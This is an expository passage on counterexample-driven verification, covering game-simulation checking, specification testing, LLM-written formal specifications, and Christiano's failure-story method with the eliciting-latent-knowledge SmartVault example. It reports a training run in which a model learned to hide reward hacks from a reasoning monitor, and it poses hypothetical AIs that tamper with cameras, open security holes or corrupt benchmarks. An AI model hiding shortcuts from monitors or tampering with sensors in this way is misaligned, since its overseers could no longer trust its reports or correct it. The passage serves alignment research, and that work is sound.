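Even a fresh sample supports conclusions only about the distribution it came from. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies a case where that distribution differed sharply from the one that mattered. A language model reads the rules of a game and writes a program that simulates it. A separate planning program uses the simulation to choose moves. The system accepts the simulation once it correctly predicts every move in a sample of about 40 games between random players.

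The game was a chess variant on a five-by-five board, with an extra rule that the player with more pieces wins if both generals are still alive after 100 moves. Random games usually end sooner, so the rule decided only 76 of 3,000 of them (about 2.5%), but it decided about half of the games between competent planners.

The rule decides about 2.5% of random games, so the chance that a sample of 40 includes none of them is (1 − 0.025)⁴⁰, or about 36%. Aguilar Martín gave GPT-5.4-mini a description of the game without the rule and ran the procedure 20 times with different samples. In ten runs, the sample contained no game that the rule decided, and nine of the ten simulations passed the test. No simulation passed in the other ten runs. Planners that used the nine accepted simulations averaged 0.345 points per game against a planner with the true rules, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.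 Two planners with the true rules scored about 0.5 each against one another. When the description included the rule, all 20 simulations passed, and planners that used them averaged 0.471.

Some of the nine simulations may have had other flaws. To isolate the effect of the missing rule, Aguilar Martín wrote a simulation by hand that was correct except for that omission. The score fell from 0.495 to 0.404, although the simulation was right about more than 98% of the positions that the planner considered. The positions it got wrong often decided who won.

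If r is the fraction of random games in which the rule matters and N is the number of games in the sample, the expected harm from accepting a simulation without the rule is

harm = (cost of the missing rule) × (1 − r)ᴺ

With a loss of 0.091 points per game, this is about 0.03 for a sample of 40 games and 0.0005 for 200. The second factor is exact if the games are independent. The formula covers only the risk that the rule never comes into play in the sampled games. The model may also omit a rule that does.

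In these experiments, Aguilar Martín gave the models more games, including games chosen to show the rule in action, but they never inferred the rule. Results varied more in a follow-up on physical systems, *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026). When the missing rule was a simple barrier, such as a wall that stops a moving cart, GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of the 111 attempts where the sample showed it. When the rule concerned a two-dimensional region, such as a disc, they recovered it in none of 156. A checker that finds a real counterexample is of limited use if the synthesizer cannot generalize from it.

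The follow-up also examined what a separate acceptance sample adds. If the model learns from 40 random runs and the checker then tests the result on 40 new ones, the rule stays hidden only if all 80 runs miss it. For a rule that matters in 2.5% of runs, that chance is about 13%, compared with 36% for the first 40 runs alone. A single sample of 80 runs would miss the rule just as often, but with a separate sample the checker can reject a program that has merely memorized its training runs.

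### Optimizing against a partial checker

A loop can accept mostly bad proposals even if its checker catches most failures. Suppose that 1% of a synthesizer's proposals are correct, 95% have a failure that the checker detects, and 4% have one that it misses. The checker catches 96% of the bad proposals. But if the loop draws proposals until one passes, the accepted proposal comes from the 5% that pass, and four out of five of those are bad.

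This example assumes that the synthesizer doesn't learn from its rejections. If it does, it may shift toward failures that the checker misses, because these avoid rejection just as correct candidates do. Which of the two becomes more common depends on which is easier for the synthesizer to produce.

Google observed a shift of this kind while training a language model. Developers often train models by rewarding successful results. A model may then learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch some of these shortcuts. The monitor is an incomplete checker because a model can take a shortcut without mentioning it.

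*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the measurements. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

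Google could tell that the model was not improving because it examined the solutions as well as counting suspicious terms. From the count alone, the model would have seemed to improve. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because there were only two small runs.

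Google cites this result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Without that penalty, training does not directly teach the model to avoid the monitor, so the monitor can stay informative. Some pressure to avoid it remains if developers discard every model that the monitor flags and train another, because they are then selecting among models just as the loop selects among proposals when it draws new ones until one passes.

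### Measuring coverage

When a checker cannot try every case, testers can at least record which kinds of case it has tried. Engineers who test computer chips and self-driving cars list the factors that might matter, such as weather, road type and other drivers' behavior for a car, and count how many tests fall into each combination. They then direct new tests to the combinations with few or none. In the four-bit example, a record of the values that each bit of x had taken would have shown that the top bit was never 1.

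Ten factors with five values each have almost ten million combinations, which is usually too many to test. They have only 1,125 pairs of values, and each test covers 45 of them. Testers therefore often aim to cover every pair, but this can miss a failure that requires three particular values at once.

The choice of coverage measure also matters. Software engineers often measure the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. The four-bit program has no branches, so a single test gives 100% coverage, even with the wrong constant. This kind of measure also doesn't detect missing code. The accepted chess simulations had no code for the 100-move rule, so a tester could have executed every line without discovering the omission.

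Coverage is more informative when testers measure it against how people or programs will use the system. For the cart, Aguilar Martín calculated where the random tests were dense enough to rule out an error as large as the missing wall, assuming that a simulation's predictions cannot change too abruptly between neighboring states. Only 1.9% of the planner's queries to its simulation fell within that region, because the planner was searching for a route to a large reward beyond the wall and random actions rarely took the cart that far. The assumption also fails at a real wall, which changes the cart's motion abruptly.

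A few well-chosen tests can help more than many random ones. Aguilar Martín also built Beacon, a small game of hidden information, and a flawed program for inferring what the players cannot see. The program agreed with the correct one on all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, yet a planner that relied on it lost every game. Replacing one of the random games with a game played by a competent planner exposed four errors. A systematic search for errors, which used no planner, found the flaw after examining 17 states. Such a search may take exponentially long in larger games, and the competent planner needs a reliable version of the game to play.

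All of these tests compared the candidate with the true rules, which Aguilar Martín had as a program. A coverage record shows only that a test reached a certain kind of case. Finding an error there also requires a way to determine the correct result.

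## Obtaining and testing a specification when the goal is stated in words

Aguilar Martín could check every simulation because the true rules of the game existed as a program. Most projects start with much less, such as a paragraph in a requirements document. Someone has to turn those words into a formal specification before a verifier can check a program against it. The verifier can then show only that the program meets the specification that person wrote.

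Translating a goal stated in words into a formal specification is hard even for experts. According to *Sciduction* (Seshia, 2012), specifications in industry are rarely complete and sometimes inconsistent, and writing a complete one can take more work than designing the system by hand. Whether verification is finished often depends on whether engineers have written enough properties, and the right ones.

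### Too weak and too strong

Let I be the set of input-output pairs that the user would accept, and F the set that the formal specification accepts. The specification is faithful if F = I. There are two ways to miss:

- too weak: F ⊈ I, meaning that F contains some wrong behavior
- too strong: I ⊈ F, meaning that F leaves out some right behavior

If the specification is too strong, the verifier may reject a correct program, or the loop may report that the problem is unrealizable. People tend to notice this mistake because they want to know why nothing passes. They are less likely to notice a specification that is too weak, because the verifier may certify a wrong program and the loop then appears to have succeeded.

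The four-bit example needs only a small change to show this. The program must clear the lowest 1 in x, but suppose that the sketch now has a second hole, a, which can be 0 or 1:

f(x) = x AND (a·x + c) modulo 16

Suppose also that the programmer reasons that clearing a bit leaves fewer 1s, and so writes the specification "the result has fewer 1s than x whenever x is above 0". The synthesizer first proposes a = 0 and c = 0, which gives a program that always returns 0. The verifier correctly proves that this program meets the specification, since 0 contains no 1s and every larger number contains at least one, and the loop stops in its first round. The program is right on 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 but wrong on the other 11 inputs.

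Of the 32 settings of a and c, only one other meets the weak specification, and it is the intended program, with a = 1 and c = 15. The original sketch had no hole a and always used x + c, so the same weak specification would have led to the right answer. The specification's flaw does no harm until someone widens the candidate space, and using a language model that can write almost any program widens it enormously.

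A specification can also be too weak and too strong at once. "The result has exactly one fewer 1 than x" is too weak because it allows a program to clear the highest 1 instead of the lowest. It is too strong because no program can satisfy it when x is 0, which has no 1s to clear.

Most specifications have two parts. A *precondition* defines the valid inputs, and a *postcondition* defines the correct outputs for each valid input. A program meets the specification if every valid input leads to a correct output, and it may do anything on the rest. A precondition that admits too few inputs therefore makes the specification as a whole too weak, since the proof does not cover the inputs it leaves out. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate the possible mistakes with a program that must find the first position of a value in a sorted list, counting from 0, or return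 −1 if the value is absent. The last column adds what each mistake does to verification:

| Mistake | Case that reveals it | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition requires a strictly increasing list | It rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | A program that returns any matching position passes |
| Precondition allows unsorted lists | It accepts the invalid list 3, 2, 3 | A correct binary search fails |
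| Postcondition does not allow −1 | It rejects −1 when the value is 24 and the list is 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | No program can pass |
| Postcondition allows any matching position | It accepts position 3 for the value 20, which first appears at position 1 | A program that returns any matching position passes |

The first and last mistakes both lead the verifier to accept the same wrong program. In a strictly increasing list each value appears only once, so any match is also the first match, and the verifier never checks a list where a match is not the first.

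### A procedure for testing a specification

Testers can look for such mistakes before any program exists:

1. Run the specification on cases that someone has already classified, including invalid inputs and wrong outputs as well as good ones.
2. Check that it is not trivial. The precondition must accept some inputs, and the postcondition must reject some outputs.
3. Look for an input on which two readings of the goal, both consistent with the cases so far, disagree about the result.
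4. Ask a person which result is right, add the answer to the classified cases, correct the specification and start again.

Bad cases are usually scarcer than good ones. One source is *mutants*, which are copies of a correct program with a small deliberate bug. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) uses mutants to test assertions, which are conditions that should hold at some point inside a program. For example, in a program that merges overlapping time intervals, the assertion "the list has at least zero elements" holds in every run, so it never exposes a mutant. The assertion "no intervals overlap", placed before the merging step, fails even when the program is correct. The paper keeps only mutants that pass at least one test and fail at least one, because a mutant that passes every test may be equivalent to the original, and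 one that fails them all is often too broken to be informative.

The check for triviality has to cover both the precondition and the postcondition. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, constructed a specification whose postcondition classified every test output correctly but whose precondition accepted none of the required inputs. A program could do anything on those inputs and still pass. They built this example to demonstrate an error that common measures miss, and it does not show how often the error occurs in practice. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*, describe a tool that generates a C program together with its specification and runs a related check after verification. Even when the proof succeeds, the tool rejects the result if the specification retains nothing substantial from the original request.

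If both readings are formulas, a solver can do the search in step 3 by looking for an input and output that one reading accepts and the other rejects. This query needs only existential quantifiers. For the readings "clear the lowest 1" and "leave exactly one fewer 1", the solver might return the input 0011 with the output 0001. A person who wanted the lowest 1 cleared will reject this output.

Independent programmers can test a specification written in ordinary language by building programs from it, since each program shows one way to interpret it. In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) had a language model describe what each of 72 AI-assisted coding projects was meant to do. A second AI agent, which saw neither the original code nor the conversation that produced it, then rebuilt each program from its description. In an example based on a real session, a cleanup tool should skip a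 customer only if both of that customer's lists are empty. The developer's summary left this rule out, and the program rebuilt from it stopped as soon as either list was empty. The AfterVibe description included the rule, and the program rebuilt from it passed every check. However, the test measures agreement with the original code, so it can't detect a mistake that appears in both the code and the description.

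The four steps make up a second counterexample loop. Its candidates are specifications, a counterexample is a behavior that the specification misclassifies, and the search is for

∃F ∀(x, y): F accepts (x, y) exactly when the user would accept (x, y)

No solver can evaluate the last part, so a person has to. People can judge only the cases they are shown, so their check of the specification is incomplete even if every answer is right.

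A user can make the number of questions finite by declaring in advance which cases are equivalent. In the method from *Specification Construction Using Behaviors, Equivalences, and SMT Solvers* (Attie, Zaraket and colleagues, 2013), the user answers a question about one case from each group of equivalent cases, and the method builds a formula from the answers. For sorting, the user might treat two lists as equivalent if they have the same length and the numbers at any two positions compare the same way in both lists. Lists of three numbers then fall into 13 groups, such as "the first two are equal and the third is larger". The user answers "in order" for four groups and "not in order" for nine, which settles the question for every list of three numbers.

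The method applies an answer about one member of a group to the whole group, so if a group contains both right and wrong behavior, the answer will be false for some members. Attie and colleagues can detect when the formulas available for writing the specification are too coarse for the grouping. For instance, formulas that only compare neighboring elements cannot express the requirement that a sorted list contain the same elements as the original. But they assume without checking that the grouping itself is correct. They argue that at least one unchecked step of this kind is unavoidable, because an informal idea has to be made formal at some point, and no earlier formal statement exists to check it against.

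### Distinguishing inputs

A user can also answer questions about the program instead of writing a specification. *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) introduced a method that uses an SMT solver to connect components from a library into loop-free programs. Lecture slides from Purdue University describe it as CEGIS with two additions: an oracle that gives the right output for any input, and the distinguishing-input queries described earlier, which search for another program that also fits the examples so far.

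Suppose the user wants to clear the lowest 1 and has the sketch with two holes but no specification. The user begins with one example, that 1111 should become 1110. This rules out the program that always returns 0, but two settings of the holes fit. One gives x AND 14, which always clears the last bit, and the other gives x AND (x − 1), the intended program. The solver finds that they differ on 0010, which the first leaves unchanged and the second turns into 0000. The user says that 0000 is right. No other setting fits both examples, so the search ends.

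This method guarantees that the surviving program does what the user wants on every input, under three conditions:

- The intended program is in the candidate space.
- Every answer is right.
- The solver's search for a rival program is exhaustive.

The intended program fits every correct answer, so correct answers never eliminate it. If the remaining program differed from it on any input, the solver would find the intended program as an alternative and query that input.

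The first condition is the hardest to check. If the sketch had only the setting a = 0, the first example would leave x AND 14 as the only program that fits. With no rival program left to ask about, the method would stop with a program that is wrong on seven of the 16 inputs. The solver shows that no other program in the space fits the answers, but it cannot show that the space contains the intended program. A final correctness query can catch this only if there is a specification to check against. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* assumes the second condition, that the oracle never answers wrongly. A single wrong answer eliminates the intended program, and the user finds out only if no other program fits the answers.

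Answering such questions is easier than writing a formula, but only if the user can work out the right output for an unfamiliar input. That is simple for four bits, but it might take most of the user's effort for a program that schedules a hospital's operating rooms.

### How well language models write specifications

Since language models can now write much of the code and many of the proofs, several teams in 2026 measured whether models can also write the specifications. Agarwal and colleagues took 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and had AI agents write a precondition and a postcondition for each one in the language of the verifier Verus. Each agent had a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. The team then ran the specifications on an average of more than 200 test cases per problem. Most of the bad cases came from "hacks", which are inputs that contestants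 wrote to break each other's programs. A specification counted as correct only if it classified every case correctly:

| Model | Accepted all right behavior | Also rejected all wrong behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

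The gap between the columns consists of specifications that are too weak but would have passed tests of correct behavior alone. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the gap is almost 19 points. Many of the errors did not come from misunderstanding the problem. The team asked GPT-5.3-Codex for ordinary Python programs for 187 problems it had specified incorrectly, and the model solved 153 of them. The three lowest scores partly reflect trouble with the specification language, because those models often wrote specifications that did not compile.

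Newer models also write specifications in Lean. A Lean specification can refer to infinitely many values, so a computer cannot always run it on a test case. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) pair each postcondition with a second version that a computer can run, and separately prove that the two agree on all valid inputs. On 300 programming problems, Claude Opus 5 wrote an acceptable specification on its first attempt 57.7% of the time, the best result among the general-purpose models. The team also trained a much smaller model, with 27 billion parameters, using the test results as its reward. Training raised its first-attempt success rate from 4.5% to 65.7%, and it succeeded within four attempts on 84.3% of the problems. Experts reviewed 100 specifications that had passed both the tests and the automated judges, and confirmed 90. The errors in the other ten were all in the definition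 of a valid input.

Le-Anh and colleagues asked models to insert assertions into correct programs. They measured separately whether the assertions ran, whether they held on the correct program, and whether they failed on mutants, since a single score can hide these differences. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, scored 0.90, 0.63 and 0.26 on the three measures. Most of its assertions were well formed, but they were poor at distinguishing correct programs from faulty ones. Training on assertions that had passed all three checks helped considerably, and in the best case it more than quadrupled the last score.

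These studies use the word "complete" in different senses. Le-Anh and colleagues call an assertion complete when it catches faults, and so is not too weak, whereas Agarwal and colleagues call a specification complete when it accepts all correct behavior, and so is not too strong.

### Tests, proofs and a language model as judge

Tests need classified cases, many of which people have to write. Asking a language model whether the specification matches the request would take less work. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, and it approved 49 (about 26%) of the 191 that compiled but had failed at least one test. A different judge might do better. Because all 191 had already failed a test, the result doesn't show how many errors a judge would catch that the tests miss.

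The AuxSpec pipeline produced 3,037 problems whose specifications had passed both the tests and the judges' review. When the team tried to prove that the two versions of each postcondition agreed, they found errors in 31 problems (1%). An expert who read the 300 test problems by hand found errors in 21 (7%). Agreement between two formal statements supports them only to the extent that their mistakes are independent, and in nine problems both versions of the postcondition contained the same misunderstanding, which a proof of agreement could not reveal.

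A failed test is easier to check than a judge's objection because it comes with a specific input and output that a person can examine. A judge is more useful for spotting a requirement that none of the tests cover, but its objection may be wrong, so it makes sense to look for a case that confirms it.

### Wrong programs that pass verification

A bad specification does harm when it lets a wrong program pass. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* They collected 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 contest problems; 500 of the programs were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three language models were given the problem statement and one program, without being told whether it was correct, and wrote a specification. The verifier Frama-C then checked the program against that specification,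 which, if faithful, should pass a correct program and fail a wrong one.

| Model | Correct programs that passed (of 500) | Wrong programs that passed (of 903) | Wrong share of all that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 69 | 47% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 53% |

With GPT-5.4-mini, a program that passed formal verification was more likely to be wrong than right. The figures in the last column depend on the mix of correct and incorrect programs, and would be lower if most programs were correct. The models were also tested with extended reasoning turned off, so the results may understate what they can do.

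In 111 of the 185 cases where a wrong program passed, the model had copied the program's error into the specification. In the other 74, the specification was too weak to expose the error. The team's automated tests classified the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. Many of the other wrong programs failed verification for unrelated reasons, such as a syntax error or a different mistake in the specification.

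Feedback from the verifier helped less than one might expect. When a proof fails, either the program or the specification may be wrong. CEGAR can settle a similar question by replaying the counterexample, but here both can only be checked against the problem statement in words. A model that keeps revising its specification until the proof succeeds may end up fitting it to a faulty program. In a version with up to three rounds of revision, the number of faithful specifications GPT-5.5 produced for wrong programs peaked after the first round.

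Reasoning in words did better than formal specifications on the narrower question of whether a program does what the problem statement asks. The team compared its approach with HoarePrompt, in which a language model describes the program's state in ordinary language at each step and then gives a verdict. On a subset of 557 programs, HoarePrompt's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct programs accepted and the share of wrong programs rejected) was 91% with GPT-5.5, 77% with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 70% with GPT-5.4-mini. The study reports far lower figures for formal specifications, but its scoring gave no credit for rejecting a wrong program unless the specification was also faithful. If every rejection of a wrong program is counted, formal specifications score between 53% and 61% on the full benchmark, where guessing would give 50%. Their main weakness is that most correct programs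 failed to verify.

Software that experts had proved correct has failed for similar reasons. In *Programming Pearls* (1986), Jon Bentley presented a binary search and argued by hand that it was correct. In 2006 Joshua Bloch pointed out that it can fail on lists of about a billion elements or more. The program finds the middle of a range by adding two positions and halving the sum, and on a long list the sum can exceed the largest 32-bit integer. Bentley's proof had treated positions as whole numbers with no upper limit. Java's standard library contained the same error for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

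Machine-checked proofs depend on assumptions too. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs found by reviewing and testing three systems that had been verified with proof tools. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. The researchers also searched specifically for errors in the verified protocols and found none. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly about the unverified software that the verified parts exchanged data with.

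## Running the loop on alignment proposals

The verified systems that failed had formal specifications, but nobody has written one that separates a safe AI from an unsafe one. Researchers who want to find flaws in an alignment proposal before building anything therefore have to search in ordinary language. Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021), the essay mentioned at the start, replaces the failing input with a *failure story*, a plausible account of how a training algorithm leads to a badly misaligned or uncompetitive AI.

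### The procedure

Christiano requires that an AI not be "egregiously misaligned" and that its algorithm be competitive. An AI is egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it, so one that only makes mistakes can still pass. An algorithm is uncompetitive if it needs far more resources, or works much less well, than a simple "benchmark" algorithm that ignores safety. Without the competitiveness condition, an AI that did nothing would meet the requirement, much as the program that always returned 0 met the weak specification for clearing a bit.

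The procedure runs roughly like this:

1. Propose a training algorithm.
2. Look for a story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive AI. If no story comes to mind, fill in more of the algorithm's details and look again.
3. Add detail to the story, to test whether it is consistent with itself and with what people know about the world.
4. If the story survives, change or replace the algorithm. If the story is inconsistent, discard it. If it depends on a kind of world that seems reasonable to rule out, state that as an explicit assumption and discard every story that violates it.
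5. Go back to step 2.

Christiano does not follow these steps in strict order. He considers several algorithms and stories at once, and he tries to find stories that defeat a whole class of algorithms, as CEGIS(T) rules out a whole class of programs with the same shape. He turns to new assumptions mainly when every algorithm looks doomed and he has no fresh ideas.

An explicit assumption works like a precondition. The original aim was a proposal x that is safe in every plausible world y. If A(y) means that world y satisfies the assumptions, the aim becomes

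∃x ∀y [ A(y) → P(x, y) ]

where → means "implies". Each new assumption makes this easier to achieve. But if an assumption is false, the claim no longer covers the real world. One of Christiano's examples is the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which is roughly that people with aligned AI can copy any strategy that a misaligned AI of similar power could use to gain influence.

Ideally, the search ends with a precise algorithm for which Christiano still cannot tell a failure story. He would then implement it and see how it works. In 2021 he put the chance of finding such an algorithm at 25–50%. He expected the case for its safety to rest on convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break it, rather than on a proof.

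He would also stop if he could unify the stories of how particular algorithms fail into a general account of why alignment is impossible. He counts this as a success too, because it could reveal which further assumptions any working approach would need.

In reply to a comment, Christiano wrote that he treats a story about how an algorithm could fail as plausible until someone shows that it is not. This lets him work quickly, since inventing one way for an algorithm to fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice.

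### Hacked cameras and hidden information

Christiano works through three rounds, beginning with an AI that learns from human feedback. The AI observes the world through cameras and acts through motors. One model learns to predict what the cameras will show after any series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for the plan whose predicted video has the highest predicted rating.

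In the failure story, the predictive model comes to represent the world more accurately than the raters do. Some plans then give the AI resources or influence in ways that affect the model's predictions but that no rater would notice. The AI could use that influence to take over the cameras and show false footage. This footage can look better than any future the AI could really bring about, so the search selects a plan that produces it.

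Christiano tested the story by asking how each step could happen. The AI might change some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole, then send an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. If its job were to design a computing cluster, it might corrupt the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. He found no contradiction in the story. He thought this kind of failure was likely in the long run but far from certain, and he rejected the algorithm because the failure was possible at all.

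The next proposal, *iterated amplification*, gives the raters AI assistants that help them evaluate plans, for instance by pointing out consequences the raters missed. The raters' better judgments then help train better assistants. The method depends on breaking hard questions into pieces that are easy enough to answer.

Christiano's story against it concerns knowledge that does not break into pieces. An AI learns from a great many videos by trying out possible models of physics and keeping a good one. The model also makes valuable predictions about events no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running. But the search that found the model took far more computation than an assistant can do when it answers a question, and it produced too many intermediate results for the assistant to memorize. The assistants therefore cannot repeat the search piece by piece to check the model. Developers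 who refuse to use a model they cannot check will have an uncompetitive AI, but if they use it, the AI may choose a plan in which computers out of view take over the cameras.

In a comment on the essay, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked why this objection had not ended the work on amplification sooner. He saw it as much the same problem that people had raised years earlier, when they pointed out that amplification would struggle to translate between two languages if the human helpers knew only one of them. Christiano replied that he had probably always been able to tell some failure story about amplification. He recalled discussing the translation example in about 2016, when he still hoped that the necessary learning could happen inside the amplification process. By early 2018 he had decided that the method needed new ingredients. A SAT solver's next candidate has to be consistent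 with the latest counterexample, but people can keep working on a candidate for years while they decide whether a counterexample is fatal.

### A story that proved inconsistent

The third proposal, *imitative generalization*, searches only for models of the world that people can understand, perhaps with the help of assistants. A model z scores well if people find it plausible and if it helps them predict the data D, such as the next pixel of a video:

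score(z) = log P(z) + log P(D | z)

P(z) is the probability people assign to z, and P(D | z) is the probability they would assign to the data D if z were true. The hope is that people could use the winning model to work out whether someone has hacked the cameras.

Suppose the best model describes the world atom by atom. It predicts the videos by simulating the atoms and reading the data off the simulated computer that stores it, so it doesn't need a concept of a camera or a person. The statement "these atoms form a camera" would help people use the model, but it doesn't improve the predictions. If people consider the statement 90% likely given the rest of the model, adding it leaves the second term unchanged and lowers the first by ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1. The search therefore leaves it out. The resulting model predicts the videos perfectly but doesn't help people detect a hacked camera.

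This story contradicts itself, because the computer that runs the simulation is part of the world, so a full simulation would have to include that computer and the simulation running on it. Christiano then looked for a weaker story without the contradiction. The AI must model some parts of the world at a rough, high level, but its model could still be lower-level than anything people are used to, or alien to them. Statements connecting that model to human concepts would still lower the score. He concluded that this weaker story could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

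The discarded story resembles a spurious counterexample in CEGAR because the error was in the account of the failure, not in the algorithm. In both methods, removing one false failure does not show that the candidate is correct, so the search continues. Christiano kept the part of the story that caused the harm and dropped the impossible part. The contradiction also rules out later stories that rely on a complete simulation of a world containing the simulator, somewhat as a new predicate rules out some later paths in CEGAR.

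However, CEGAR's replay can also confirm a failure, while Christiano can only add detail to a story and look for contradictions. Even if he finds none, the story may still be impossible for a reason nobody has noticed, and he accepts that more detail could reveal other inconsistencies in this one.

### The SmartVault

All three stories involve an AI whose predictions depend on facts that people cannot see. In December 2021 Christiano's organization, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), made this a separate research problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to train a model to report what it has learned about events off camera.

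Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with cameras and many mechanical devices. These are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates them, using much the same design as in the human-feedback example. A *predictor* forecasts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, people judge the forecasts, and the AI carries out the actions that lead to the best-looking one. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor can forecast the picture correctly only if its internal calculations reflect the tampering in some way, even though the picture does not. This hidden information is the *latent knowledge* in the report's title.

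The baseline strategy adds a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in cases they cannot follow.

To construct a counterexample, the authors assume that the predictor works as a *Bayes net*, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. The people have a Bayes net of their own, with variables such as "where the diamond is". Training could then produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* finds the parts of the predictor's network that correspond to a human variable and works out its value from them. The *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions, and calculates what a person would conclude from them. For the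 question about the pedestal, they might answer like this:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | diamond | yes | yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | empty pedestal | no | no |
| A robber takes it and leaves a perfect fake | diamond | no | yes |

People can label the first two cases correctly, and both reporters fit those labels perfectly. In the four-bit example, the constants 7 and 15 gave the same results on every input below 8, but one larger input was enough to tell them apart. A case that distinguishes the reporters is also easy to describe, but a person who watched the video would wrongly answer "yes", so training on that label would favor the wrong reporter. Any other labeling mistake also favors the human simulator, because it copies the mistake.

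### The builder-breaker game

Christiano and colleagues describe this exchange as one round of a game between a *builder*, who proposes strategies, and a *breaker*, who looks for ways they could fail:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, which is a way the world could be in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in that case.
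4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder tries to show that the breaker's scenario is implausible, by asking for more detail and finding an inconsistency, or by arguing that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder succeeds, the breaker has to find a new test case. If not, the builder has to find a new strategy, though the builder can often revise the description in step 3 first.

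The breaker only has to show that the test case is logically consistent and physically possible, not that it is likely. But the failure must be clear. The model must understand the question, its answer must be unambiguously wrong, and it must "know" that the answer is wrong. The best evidence of such knowledge is that the model correctly predicts an event's effects while denying that the event occurred. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a clear case, but if its carbon atoms were replaced one at a time over many years, people could disagree about whether anyone had stolen it.

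The authors have no formal definition of knowledge. In a comment on *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, one of them wrote that they had no precise definition of "no ambiguity" either, and was more comfortable using the idea to judge a particular counterexample than trying to define it.

Each Bayes net is a simplified model of just one way a predictor might work, so it is not an abstraction in CEGAR's sense, which would cover every behavior of the real system. A strategy that fails on a Bayes net does not work in the worst case. If it succeeds, the authors would go on to other test cases, because it may still fail on a messier AI.

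### A repair and its counterexample

The baseline's labels come from people who see only the video and the actions. One repair is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then supply the training labels. Those labels can be right even when the observers are wrong.

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the picture is genuine. A reporter that simulated this observer would give an answer that doesn't match the operator's label, so training would penalize it.

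The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, one who checks all hundred weaknesses. If the predictor correctly predicts a normal picture after the tampering, it must have identified the weakness that the operator used, and the simulated observer can find it too. If the predictor missed the weakness, the direct translator gives the wrong answer as well. The training data therefore gives the direct translator no advantage. The two reporters give different answers only when the AI uses an attack that no person would understand, such as one that corrupts the computer's memory through an unfamiliar effect in its transistors. The simulated observer then finds nothing wrong, so the reporter's answer is that the diamond is safe.

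The report continues through several more repairs, each with its own counterexample:

| Repair | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| AI assistants teach people more about the world, so that they can label harder cases | Teaching people everything the predictor has learned may take far more computation than training the predictor did |
| People adopt whatever model of the world predicts best | The best model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber" |
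| Training penalizes complicated reporters | If the predictor is large enough, translating from it is more complicated than simulating a person |
| Training penalizes slow reporters | Simulating a person may also be faster than translating from a very large predictor |
| Training penalizes reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's calculation | What people will believe may be settled at an earlier stage than what is true |

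In the last counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering is complete, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still uncertain. A reporter under pressure to answer early can save work by reporting what people will believe.

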